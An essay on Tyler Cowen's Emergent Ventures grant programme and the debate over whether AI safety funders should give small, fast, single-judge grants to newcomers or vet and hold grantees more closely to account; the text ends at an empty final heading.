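# Emergent Ventures and Small, Fast Grants for New AI Safety Talent

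## How Emergent Ventures selects and funds people

Emergent Ventures gives small grants and fellowships to individuals. The economist Tyler Cowen runs the programme from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University in Virginia. People apply with a short proposal on almost any subject, and Cowen decides, mostly alone, whom to fund. Winners since 2018 have included teenage roboticists, archaeologists, podcasters, pianists, and people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI).

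Some people in AI safety (research, policy work and writing meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) would like to fund newcomers to their field in much the same way, quickly, in small sums and on one person's judgement. Others want funders to check applicants' ability, conduct and plans more closely before paying them. They also want funders and grantees to be more accountable by explaining decisions, reporting results and answering for mistakes. Cowen started from a complaint about philanthropy in general, not about AI safety in particular.

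The Mercatus Center announced the programme in July 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the technology investor Peter Thiel. Blake Masters, the foundation's president, argued that academics avoid risk because they want their peers' esteem, and venture capitalists avoid it because they want reliable profits, which leaves a gap for promising but unproven ideas. Applications opened that September. In the opening announcement on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), Cowen described the kinds of applicants he hoped to hear from, such as an 18-year-old social scientist who wants to fly to Boston to meet a possible mentor, or a blogger willing to move to Sacramento to cover California's state government. Fellows would spend time in residence at Mercatus, and other winners would get a grant in one payment or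 a few instalments.

### From application to money

Cowen capped proposals at 1,500 words, with room for supplementary documents, and warned that he would not fund people who could not explain their plans within that limit. He also asked applicants to name a mainstream view they absolutely agree with, reversing the fashionable question about contrarian views. The pseudonymous forum writer technicalities wrote in *Emergent Ventures AI* (2022) that the whole form was under two A4 pages and that credentials count for very little. The minimum age is 13, according to Granted AI, a grants directory that reproduces Mercatus's programme page.

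The programme does not advertise. In an American Economic Association questionnaire, Cowen said that this was deliberate, to avoid a flood of applications, and that people, mostly past winners, recommend projects to him almost every day. Yet in a 2021 George Mason University podcast, *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is*, he described the grants as "something you can win that's not about connections." A stranger can still win through the open form, but a friend of a past winner is more likely to hear about the programme and may arrive with a recommendation.

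*Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation* treats this narrow reach as part of the selection. Harvard attracts nearly everyone it might want and many more, so it needs a large admissions office to sort them. Cowen's blog, with its obscure links and indifference to viral topics, puts off most readers and keeps those who think somewhat as he does, so much of the sorting happens before anyone applies. As evidence, the essay cites an acceptance rate from the writer Tony Kulesa. In May 2020, when Cowen had received roughly 800 applications in all, he said that about 10% of applicants won, while Harvard, Princeton and Yale accepted between 5% and 7% in 2021. That comparison is weak support, since a lenient judge with an ordinary pool would produce the same figure. The essay seems sounder when it warns that mass publicity could spoil the pool by attracting conventional strivers who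 want the grant as a credential. In 2025, TIME magazine put Cowen on its list of the 100 most influential people in philanthropy (George Mason University, 2025).

Emergent Ventures has a very simple process for reviewing proposals. In Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, an early interview, Cowen described his "software" as paper, a pen and several piles of printed applications at home. He read everything, sometimes asked for more information, and consulted referees when he thought it useful. In his later answers to the economists' questionnaire, he said that he sends many proposals, but not all, out for review, and picks reviewers who know a technical area that he may not. The referees only advise, so Cowen is a sole evaluator, meaning he can approve or refuse a grant without a committee. Many other grantmakers (people who find, judge and recommend or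 approve grants) can only recommend a grant and wait for someone else to decide.

Cowen gave Mercatus a few reasons for turning people down. Some ambitious proposals lacked the detail to convince him they were feasible, some clever ones were in fields that already had plenty of money, and some applicants had ignored the instructions. When the economists asked him what the most common mistake was, he suggested it was timidity.

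His taste in people is more particular. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview about Cowen's book on spotting talent, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to react to a series of traits. Humility makes Cowen suspicious, because he expects most people who will make something of themselves to be arrogant. He is fine with a 15-year-old who has a chip on their shoulder. He thinks a needlessly well-dressed 20-year-old looks too conformist, though he would not rule that person out. These are hunches, and he predicted beforehand that his answers would mostly be indeterminate. In *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce*, he told another interviewer, Walker, that a double-digit number of winners, typically aged 14 to 20, were extraordinarily promising, but that he was not very sure he could pick out the best of them.

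Cowen gives rejected applicants no feedback because there are too many of them, but they may submit a revised or new proposal. He announces the winners on his blog in cohorts, with a few words on each. A complete entry in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026) reads "Ben Vyshedskiy, Harvard, biology podcast." Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026) has an equally brief entry for an 18-year-old in Gothenburg who works on AI evaluations. Neither list gives amounts or Cowen's reasons. Some entries describe the grant only as "general career support", which can be close to a career-transition grant that covers living expenses while someone learns a new field or tries to enter it.

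Mercatus Center's *Initiatives*, the programme's current description, gives no grant size, decision time or acceptance rate. The best figure for size dates from 2019, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* put the median between $10,000 and $25,000. Cowen promised in 2018 only that he would process most applications promptly. Mercatus Center's *Emergent Ventures* advertised decisions in under 14 days, but for Fast Grants, its Covid-19 offshoot. An unofficial guide, Merge Club's *emergent ventures*, tells applicants to expect $1,000 to $50,000, an answer in two to three weeks, an interview of 10 to 15 minutes if they get that far, and a one-page contract. That may well match what winners have experienced, but Mercatus makes no such commitments on the pages cited here.

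Cowen did spell out the reporting requirement at the start. A winner typically writes one or two pages about a year after the award, and may write more later. He reasoned that anyone who cannot show progress in a short report has probably not made any. Checks before payment are also light. Referees can test an idea, but Cowen told the economists that he has no systematic data on how applicants behave elsewhere.

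Some winners value contacts or advice more than the money. Leonard Bogdonoff, a machine-learning specialist who was building a database of graffiti, received $10,000 and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was "not a make-or-break amount"; he valued the access to Cowen's circle more. Harshita Arora, then 17 and working on brain-computer interfaces, also hoped to meet experts. A senior editor at a large American newspaper wrote a detailed proposal that asked for career advice and no money. These cases make it harder to estimate a grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. By Bogdonoff's own account, the $10,000 may have changed little, but an introduction could have changed a good deal, and a one-line entry in a cohort list doesn't record either effect.

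### Three complaints about foundations

Cowen set out the theory behind Emergent Ventures in autumn 2018, in *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*. He argued that foundations suffer from three biases, the first of which is towards whatever already has funding. Philanthropists, like buyers of ordinary shares, give too much weight to past performance and too little to new ideas. They could instead behave like venture capitalists and accept many losses for the sake of a few large gains. Cowen therefore expected most of the projects he funded to fail. This makes the programme hard to judge, because a single failure is only weak evidence against it and a few striking successes could reflect luck rather than skill in choosing projects.

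His second complaint is that large foundations have too many veto points. A proposal passes through several layers of staff before it reaches the person who decides, and any layer can stop it. Suppose that four people must approve a proposal in turn, each judging independently. A conventional proposal that each approves 95% of the time gets through about 81% of the time, while a strange one that each approves 60% of the time gets through about 13% of the time. Cowen adds that staff have little incentive to pass risky or controversial ideas up to their superiors, because they know that doing so seldom helps their careers. Emergent Ventures has "only one layer of 'no'", so nobody else can stop a bad proposal that wins over the sole evaluator. Cowen accepts that he will make mistakes, but he asks readers to weigh them against the benefits and notes that foundations make mistakes too.

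The third bias is towards large grants, because each grant has a fixed cost in staff time and paperwork. If approving a grant of any size costs a foundation $5,000 (again an invented figure), this adds 50% to the cost of a $10,000 grant and 1% to the cost of a $500,000 one. Small requests stop being worth the trouble, and many people never make them.

Cowen's remedy is a "pop-up foundation", in which one evaluator with hardly any staff gives away a fixed sum and closes the foundation when the money is gone. He compares it to a Singaporean food stall, where low costs let a cook serve exactly the food he or she believes in. Because the evaluator expects to return to other work, he or she has no institution to protect and less reason to be timid. Cowen told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the formal overhead of Emergent Ventures was "literally zero", but he donates his time, and at the launch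 he expected to spend a significant amount of it on the programme nearly every day. The programme therefore relies on the unpaid work of one well-connected economist, and a funder who copied the design with a salaried evaluator would have to budget for that work. Cowen allows for this, saying that other evaluators could charge a fee.

Cowen wanted a larger share of philanthropy, though not all of it, to work this way. He insisted that the growth come from competing evaluators, because giving one evaluator an ever larger portfolio would bring back the faults of the big foundation. A donor might give $1 million to a pop-up under the psychologist Steven Pinker or the novelist Jhumpa Lahiri, then choose among different people three years later. A large foundation could also give part of its budget to an evaluator it chose. This is close to regranting, in which a funder gives chosen experts budgets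 to make grants on their own judgement. Competition would also reduce the main weakness of a sole evaluator, since an applicant who did not suit one judge's taste could try another. In 2019 he said that he wanted to see "a dozen or 20" imitators and would count the programme a success if it had inspired some.

### Growth since 2018

By May 2019 Emergent Ventures had raised more than $4.25 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and a year later the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2020) introduced it as a $5 million fund. The 2021 podcast page gives a total of $60 million for more than 200 projects, but that probably includes Fast Grants, which alone raised over $50 million. George Mason University counted more than 1,000 individual winners by June 2025. Cowen announced the 58th cohort in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 58th cohort*, and the 59th in September.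 Emergent Atlas' *All 1082 grantees*, an unofficial directory, listed 1,082 grantees by May 2026, including those from the regional programmes.

Cowen told Mercatus early on that he did not see the programme growing tenfold, because it took so much of his time and attention. A 10% award rate on 800 applications implies some 80 winners in the first 20 months, or four a month. For 2025, Emergent Atlas lists 164 entries across eleven cohorts of the main programme, or nearly fourteen a month. The pop-up is still open, and its pace has risen roughly three to four times, which is well short of tenfold but gives the same evaluator a larger portfolio. If one applicant in ten still wins, the programme now receives more than thirty applications a week. Cowen promised in 2018 to review every application personally, and in 2025 he told TIME that he screens most of them himself.

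Mercatus has added branches to Emergent Ventures. Emergent Ventures India began in 2020, and in April 2022 Cowen opened a tranche for AI talent in emerging economies, according to EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*. Mercatus Center's *New Emergent Ventures Vertical Supports Talent Identification Projects* introduced another branch, which funds people who look for overlooked talent in science and technology. Its application is meant to take under 30 minutes. Emergent Ventures also has dedicated support for projects on Ukraine and on Africa and the Caribbean.

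People other than Cowen help judge applications in these branches. Shruti Rajagopalan, a former applicant, runs the Indian branch, and Cowen credited Rasheed Griffith on Marginal Revolution with leading a cohort of grants related to Africa. This spreads the work over more evaluators, as Cowen had recommended, but they share a host institution and a brand. The pop-ups he imagined in 2018 would have competed with one another for donors.

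## The case for funding AI safety newcomers this way

Several AI safety funders already work much like Cowen's Emergent Ventures. They make small grants, decide quickly and let one person approve a project. Hardly any of them credit the programme, though, and hardly anyone explicitly urges the field to copy it.

The clearest exception is the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and pays for AI prototypes. Cowen is its Founding Fellow. The institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* names Emergent Ventures as the inspiration for grants with quick decisions and little administration. Three people lead the programme, so it has no sole evaluator, and only some of its projects concern AI safety. The winners in its *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* include a researcher in Oxford who trains models to report accurately what influenced their answers, and another person looking for unattributed translations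 of early modern philosophy. Cowen's 2022 tranche for AI talent did not require winners to work on safety either.

The arguments for this approach come mostly from people who defend speed, small sums or individual discretion for their own reasons. Staff at Coefficient Giving and Manifund, two very different AI safety funders, make many of these arguments without mentioning Emergent Ventures.

### More money than people to give it away

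Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, expected about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor, Good Ventures, alone (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). For comparison, Berger (2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) reported a record total of over $1 billion in 2025 for all of Coefficient's causes, which include global health and animal welfare.

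Very few people choose where this money goes. A rough estimate from March 2026 puts the number who investigate and recommend AI safety grants at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide. According to a recruitment post by lukeprog, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when a position stays empty, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient also closed a request for proposals because it needed the staff elsewhere. Because lukeprog was recruiting, he had a strong incentive to stress the shortage.

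Company listings could bring in much more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Four days later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the company's charitable commitments at about $144 billion, counting its Public Benefit Fund, the shares employees have pledged and the shares it will add to match them. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they are not legally bound to give it.

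Much of this will go to other causes, and most of it will come late. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until the following autumn. Pollard also cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. That estimate assumes that donors spend a tenth of some $370 billion each year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and that share prices hold up. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked several people how likely AI companies' valuations or revenue were to fall 80% within two years, and one would have guessed at least 10%.

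Marcus Abramovitch disputed that grantmakers are scarce. Replying to lukeprog, he estimated that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety and about 50 grantmakers serve them, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation employs ten people, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that it is better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if somebody paid them. That seems right to me for newcomers, because a count of existing staff leaves them out.

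The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had a different objection. That fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that look good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works. lukeprog replied that some of those organisations want money from other donors or are waiting in Coefficient's queue, and that his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders. Another commenter, Buhl, wondered why Coefficient didn't simply investigate each grant less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, thought funders had already begun to do so over the past year.

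### What a small grant costs to review

Buhl's question matters most for small grants, because each grant has a fixed review cost. Suppose every review takes 20 hours of staff time and costs $2,000. The $2,000 is 40% of a $5,000 grant but 0.4% of a $500,000 grant. A grantmaker with 1,600 hours a year for reviews could complete 80, giving away $400,000 in small grants or $40 million in large ones. A funder with plenty of money and few staff will choose the large ones. Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, rarely considers grants under $200,000.

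By itself, then, the grantmaker shortage is a reason to avoid small grants. It supports them only if funders review them much more cheaply. If a two-hour review costs $200, that is 4% of a $5,000 grant, and the same grantmaker could make 800 grants a year. Those grants would total only $4 million, so small grants cannot use up a budget like Coefficient's. They are worth making only if they reach people whom larger grants miss.

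A lighter review will also let through more bad grants. In the same example, it saves $1,800 per grant, or $180,000 over 100 grants, which is enough for 36 grants of $5,000. The funder comes out ahead unless the lighter review wastes more than 36 extra grants in every 100. For $500,000 grants, one extra failure in about 280 would cancel the saving. This arithmetic counts only the money lost on bad grants, not any harm a grantee does.

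### Delay and the missing track record

People who want faster grants also point to the speed of AI progress. According to lukeprog, many employees of the leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research and development entirely within a year or two. Applicants for AI safety grants often wait three to six months for a decision, and if the next two years matter most, six months is a quarter of the time available. An advocacy project aimed at an election or a new law may also be useless if its money arrives after the vote.

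An established organisation can usually live on its reserves while it waits for a grant, but someone who has just left university or a job may have to take other work. However, forecasts of rapid AI progress also weaken the case for some career-transition grants. If a beginner needs a year of study before doing useful research, and AI can do that research a year later, the grant achieves little. The case for fast funding is stronger for costs such as computing time or travel, which Manifund gives as examples of urgent needs.

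Newcomers also often need money to produce the work that would persuade a funder to support them. Manifund reasons that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million probably has a public record and people to raise funds, so the large funders should already know about it. A few thousand dollars can give an unknown researcher time to produce work that the next funder can judge. Manifund's example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Two early backers publicly explained why they supported it, and Manifund thinks this probably helped it raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

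Credentials may also affect who becomes a grantmaker. lukeprog wrote that generalist roles at Coefficient often suit people straight out of university and named four colleagues as examples. A reader, Jenna Parr, replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

### How Manifund spreads the decisions

Manifund tries to address the shortage through regranting. Donors pay into a shared pool or add to the budgets of particular experts, called regrantors. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for its 2025 programme when it announced the first ten regrantors, each with an independent budget of at least $100,000. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early and have time to find more. It mostly avoids existing grantmakers because they can often get a project funded some other way, so giving them a budget would make less difference.

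A regrantor can pick from the proposals on Manifund's website, but Manifund prefers grants to people in the regrantor's network whom the large funders have not noticed. The regrantor can offer money before anyone applies. A typical grant is between $5,000 and $50,000. The regrantor approves it alone and publishes an explanation. Manifund then handles the logistics and, when necessary, gets the money into the grantee's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

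The experts keep their ordinary jobs at places such as Google DeepMind and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Manifund would like them to spend at least five hours a month on their grants. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $6,000 a year, or 6% of a $100,000 budget. Manifund also asks large donors for another 5% for its own costs. Together, these costs are far below the 40% in the earlier example, though five hours a month leaves little time for checking claims.

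One of the ten, Aidan O'Gara, already made grants at Longview. The Manifund budget allowed O'Gara to make smaller grants than Longview usually considers, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. The same person judged projects in both places, which suggests that much of the fixed cost comes from an institution's procedures and concern for its reputation. Cowen made a similar complaint about large foundations.

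Manifund's ten evaluators give applicants the choice of judges that Cowen wanted from competing pop-ups, and a specialist in AI evaluations does not have to judge a policy proposal. Manifund tries to choose people from different cities, subjects and employers, but most of the first ten already worked in AI safety or at AI companies, so they may share assumptions that an outsider like Cowen would not. Someone the evaluators don't know may also have a better chance through Cowen's open application form.

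In 2026 people around Manifund started several more fast programmes, some with deadlines only days away. Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth organised a $1 million round for AI safety and recruited three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. They also want to build a public list of projects that need money. Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of very small grants and launched a programme the same day. Gao soon made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety. Gao's programme is probably the most similar of these to Cowen's pop-up foundation, because it has one judge, small grants and a stated preference for unusual ideas. Manifund's own incubator, Surplus, raised $1.5 million for software start-ups meant to benefit the public.

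### Starting what others can expand

Some advocates of small funders think the main job of these funders is to start projects that richer donors can take over. New donors with billions to spend will at first have to choose among organisations that already exist. Whoever pays for a project's first six months may therefore influence where much larger sums go later. A variety of small funders can also back strategies that one large funder would reject, and support watchdogs that would lose their independence if they took money linked to an AI company.

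The best-known precedent only partly supports this argument. In 2019 Coefficient, under its old name, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff, and it now takes around 100 fellows at a time. The early grant helped create something that could expand, but it came from the field's largest funder and was five times the top of Manifund's usual range. Coefficient also helped Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith.

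Large funders are now trying to do more of this themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to launch ambitious AI safety projects. But lukeprog concedes that finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project begin takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient will probably reserve that effort for projects that could become large, while a small funder can try a $10,000 idea that may never need more than $50,000.

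### Mike McCormick and Halcyon Futures

Cowen gave a grant to Mike McCormick, a venture capitalist in San Francisco, "to see if the Emergent Ventures model can be scaled." Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 23rd cohort* listed the grant in December 2022 but gave no amount or plan.

McCormick was a partner at the venture capital firm GPV until that year. He explained in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that unusual investments were hard to make there because he had to convince a whole committee. Venture capital also gave him no way to support policy work or nonprofit research. He left and began making grants in AI safety and biosecurity, which he says led him to start the nonprofit Halcyon Futures around 2023. It is hard to tell how much Cowen's grant contributed.

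Halcyon has kept Emergent Ventures' practice of betting early on individuals, but it looks for very different people. Cowen's most promising winners are often teenagers, while McCormick wants newcomers to AI safety who have founded companies or held senior posts in business, government or universities. He thinks such a person may turn up at an AI safety conference, find that everyone else is about 23, and quietly leave. Most of Halcyon's newcomers receive no grant because they already have enough money. McCormick offers them advice, introductions and the company of people they regard as equals.

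Eric Ho, who ran the recruitment company RippleMatch, did get a grant. He had become worried about AI but was unsure what to do. McCormick asked whether a career-transition grant, with another for the company's head of AI, would persuade him to quit, and Ho said yes. Halcyon then introduced the pair to AI researchers at a retreat, where they came across interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They founded Goodfire to work on it. Halcyon invested in its first round, and Anthropic and several venture firms invested later. Because Ho said before taking the money that it would persuade him to quit, this is better evidence that a grant made a difference than most funders can offer. But the account comes from McCormick, who has a stake in Goodfire.

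By October 2025, McCormick said, Halcyon had helped to start 16 organisations, which had raised about $250 million between them. It had also added a venture fund, and between a quarter and a third of the fund's investments had come through Halcyon's work on career changes. Halcyon also does some work with less established people. In MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, Matican and McCormick offer to mentor fellows who want to build products or organisations in AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

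## The case for closer vetting and accountability

A funder who relies on a short proposal and a quick interview learns little about how applicants treat colleagues or whether their past results were honest. In its questionnaire, the American Economic Association asked funders what safeguards they had against supporting people who engage in misconduct, giving examples such as requiring applicants to disclose investigations by an employer. It also asked what happens if a victim reports harassment by a grantee. In his reply, Cowen conceded that he lacked data on applicants, though he wrote that Emergent Ventures is "very keen to choose winners whose behavior will reflect well" on it. He did not mention a disclosure rule or a procedure for complaints.

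At least one winner's racist posts came to light after the award. In June 2021 Cowen funded political writer Richard Hanania's think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, according to Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 15th cohort* (2021). In August 2023 HuffPost reported that Hanania had written racist posts under a pseudonym around 2010. Hanania acknowledged that the posts had "encouraged racism, misogyny, misanthropy, trolling and overall bad faith" and said he now found many of his former beliefs repulsive, Inside Higher Ed reported. The Nation's *Why Does This Racist Keep Getting Silicon Valley Money?*, a hostile opinion piece that also mentioned Mercatus's support, argued from his recent posts that he had changed far less than he claimed.

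The grant had nothing to do with AI, and it is weaker evidence for vetting than it may seem. HuffPost used a data breach to connect Hanania to the pseudonym, so a few calls to referees in 2021 would probably have turned up nothing. The lack of accountability is more troubling. In his announcement, Cowen explained the award only with the phrase "to pursue their new mission", so readers cannot tell what he valued in the project or what he knew about its founder.

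### What checks catch

Better evidence comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has made small grants since 2017 and in recent years has mostly supported work on AI risk. It is part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million in total.

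*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), by one of the fund's grantmakers, describes applications that looked good until somebody checked. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch it was common. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. Linch also investigated rumours about an applicant and found enough to refuse the grant. The kinds of problem Linch had in mind were plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to colleagues. Checking did not always help. While Linch was looking into minor warning signs about one applicant, another funder paid them, apparently without the same checks, and as far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true.

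Linch chose these cases partly because they involved possible harm, so they cannot show how common such applicants are. The LTFF turned most projects down simply because it did not expect them to do enough good for the money.

Linch's main concern was adverse selection, meaning that projects still looking for money are disproportionately those other funders have rejected. Some donors told a colleague of Linch's that they had funded projects because they were sure the LTFF would and they could pay faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. Adding evaluators makes it more likely that a bad project gets funded. If ten funders judge one independently and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. But the same calculation applies to a brilliant project that nine in ten funders would refuse, which is why Cowen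 wants many evaluators.

Scott Alexander asked Linch why grantmakers couldn't have a private channel for questions about applicants, and Linch was already working on one. Another reader, Yellow, disliked the idea, arguing that if an applicant has faked data, the funder should say so publicly, and if somebody merely found the work mediocre, the next funder should form its own opinion. A private channel may stop dishonest applicants from going from funder to funder, but it also leaves honest applicants unable to answer rumours they don't hear about.

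### When a check pays

Austin Chen of Manifund told Linch that funding AI safety was more like investing in very young companies, where one enormous success makes up for 99 failures. Suppose one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest have no effect. A funder who funds them all does 600 units of net good. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, the funder does 1,000 units of net harm, so careful filtering matters a great deal. Chen expected reality to look more like the first case. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that an investor can lose only the investment, but a grantee who does combative, unconvincing outreach or handles dangerous information badly can do damage far beyond the size of the grant.

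A funder can turn this disagreement into a test. A check on a proposed grant is worth making if:

*chance of a harmful grant × share of harmful grants caught × harm done by each > cost of checking + good lost to delay and wrong refusals*

Suppose that 1% of proposed grants would do harm, that each of these would do $200,000 of damage, and that a check catches half of them. The check then prevents an average of $1,000 of damage per proposed grant (0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000), so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that, including the value of any good it prevents. Two hours of staff time at $100 an hour cost $200. If the check also makes the funder wrongly refuse one proposal in 50, and each of those would have done $30,000 of good, that adds $600 and leaves $200 for the cost of delay. A 20-hour review at the same wage costs $2,000, which exceeds the $1,000 limit even without counting delay.

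These values are hypothetical, and the limit is proportional to each of them. If a bad grant did $2 million of harm, the limit would be $10,000. That might suit an applicant who wants to run a residential camp for teenagers or lobby politicians in the name of AI safety, but it seems far too high for one who wants to study at home for six months.

Chen thought background checks with other funders were worth doing only for grants above about $50,000, since every extra step delays the applicant's money. Manifund had consulted two other funders about only two of its first 20 or so grants. The test suggests that the type of work matters more than a convenient size cutoff, because $5,000 can pay for a reckless publication. Joel Becker, commenting on the LTFF's procedures, proposed that a junior grantmaker rate how much harm each project could do and a senior one look only at those above a set level.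 Most applicants would then get their answer without waiting for the second check.

Cowen's small first grants are a partial substitute for vetting. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they help him identify skilled people, and that grantees who showed progress would probably get more support. A first payment of $10,000 limits the money at risk, and he may learn more from it than from a reference. But it does not protect anyone the grantee mistreats in the meantime.

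### Taste and networks

A programme that relies on referrals and one person's judgement could fill up with friends of friends who share the judge's enthusiasms. Adding more judges, the obvious remedy, doesn't necessarily bring in more outsiders.

The LTFF had several managers and an open application form, but it still favoured people its managers knew. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote that her colleagues had very little time, so they relied on personal contacts and other people's impressions. Applicants from effective altruism and neighbouring circles got money more easily, and the fund was more likely to miss promising strangers. Kagan later decided not to return, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

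A large committee can have the same problem. The Laude Institute, founded by the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, runs a competition for ambitious AI research with $17.25 million of American public money alongside private funds. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, found that of 13 academics on the selection committee who might plausibly have applied, eight were on teams that received money in the first round, including one who was on two teams. Bak-Coleman was criticising the programme, not defending sole evaluators. But a committee that can fund its own members has a conflict of interest that Cowen avoids because he does not apply for his own grants.

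Kagan proposed hiring people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The LTFF's chair at the time had tried hiring people she rated less highly and found that it slowed her down. They would reject an application she thought excellent or overlook a serious drawback, and because she couldn't tell when they had, she read the whole application again herself. If she was right, extra judges save time only when the person in charge trusts them enough not to repeat their work. Cowen's suggestion of separate, competing evaluators avoids this duplication but leaves each evaluator's mistakes uncorrected.

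### The 2022 tranche for AI talent

A funder open to almost any subject may also pay for work that AI safety researchers consider harmful. Cowen's 2022 tranche for AI talent raised this worry. The money came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Marginal Revolution's announcement, *AI for Emergent Ventures*, said that credential requirements, long review times and ageism kept talented people from seeking support. It asked applicants to use the ordinary form and explain how their project related to AI, but did not mention safety.

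Someone posted about the grants on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and a reader was appalled. Three weeks earlier, the poster had published a detailed story about an AI killing everyone, and now seemed to be advertising money for AI research. The poster replied that Cowen and Schmidt would give the money away whatever LessWrong did. They hadn't restricted the grants to safety, as the poster thought they should have, but they hadn't excluded it either, so every safety researcher who won a grant would take money that might otherwise have paid for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. The reader pointed out that the post included none of this reasoning, then apologised for overreacting.

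The reply is a good reason for safety researchers to apply. It holds if AI applicants compete for a fixed budget, which seems likely, since Cowen warned that funds were limited. But an applicant who loses a place may find money elsewhere, so a safety grant won't necessarily prevent a capabilities project. The argument also doesn't justify setting up the tranche, because if two winners in ten work on safety, the other eight are still free to speed up AI.

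Requiring safety work would help only if the judge could recognise it. Linch recalled an application that used many fashionable terms and had some endorsements from people in the field. After reading it closely and discussing it, the LTFF's managers could not see how it differed from ordinary capabilities research. Cowen would need specialist referees to judge a case like that.

### Beginners and easy money

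Career-transition grants have drawn complaints even from people who benefited from such support. One researcher argued on LessWrong that funders should keep early-career grants but set a higher bar. The researcher wrote that funders had tried such grants many times, especially through the LTFF, and that the grants had not yet produced research that changed the field. The researcher considered this only slight evidence against the grants, since nobody had expected a high success rate, but said that as word of the money spread, more of the applicants were insincere. The researcher had no statistics and based these claims on meeting many grantees.

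Another commenter agreed that the bar should be high but wanted different criteria. Experienced researchers in alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) would mentor newcomers lightly for at least a year and judge how their thinking developed. Those they chose would get money for two years or more, with few required results. This plan involves much more vetting before the grant and much less accountability after it. It would also exclude people who had not yet met an experienced researcher, the group an open application form is best at reaching.

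The LTFF limited pay to discourage insincere applicants. It often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry, which it hoped would be enough to keep able people from taking industry jobs but not enough to attract those who mainly wanted a salary without a supervisor.

Asking why nobody else has funded an applicant can also help. In the fund's 2021 grant reports, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, wrote that he often hesitated to fund doctorates because strong students can usually get money from universities or governments, so the LTFF would tend to see those whom others had turned down. He still backed a $250,000 grant to Amon Elders. A closer look had removed the reason for doubt, since Elders had received five offers of a place and was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit.

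There is also a case against spending much effort on applicants near the minimum standard for funding. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advised a new grantmaker that most value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than the minimum, and that sorting projects near the minimum matters less. If so, an hour spent deciding between two mediocre beginners would be better spent looking for an excellent one. This advice doesn't address harmful projects, since a project can look excellent and still have a dishonest founder.

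### Two stricter processes

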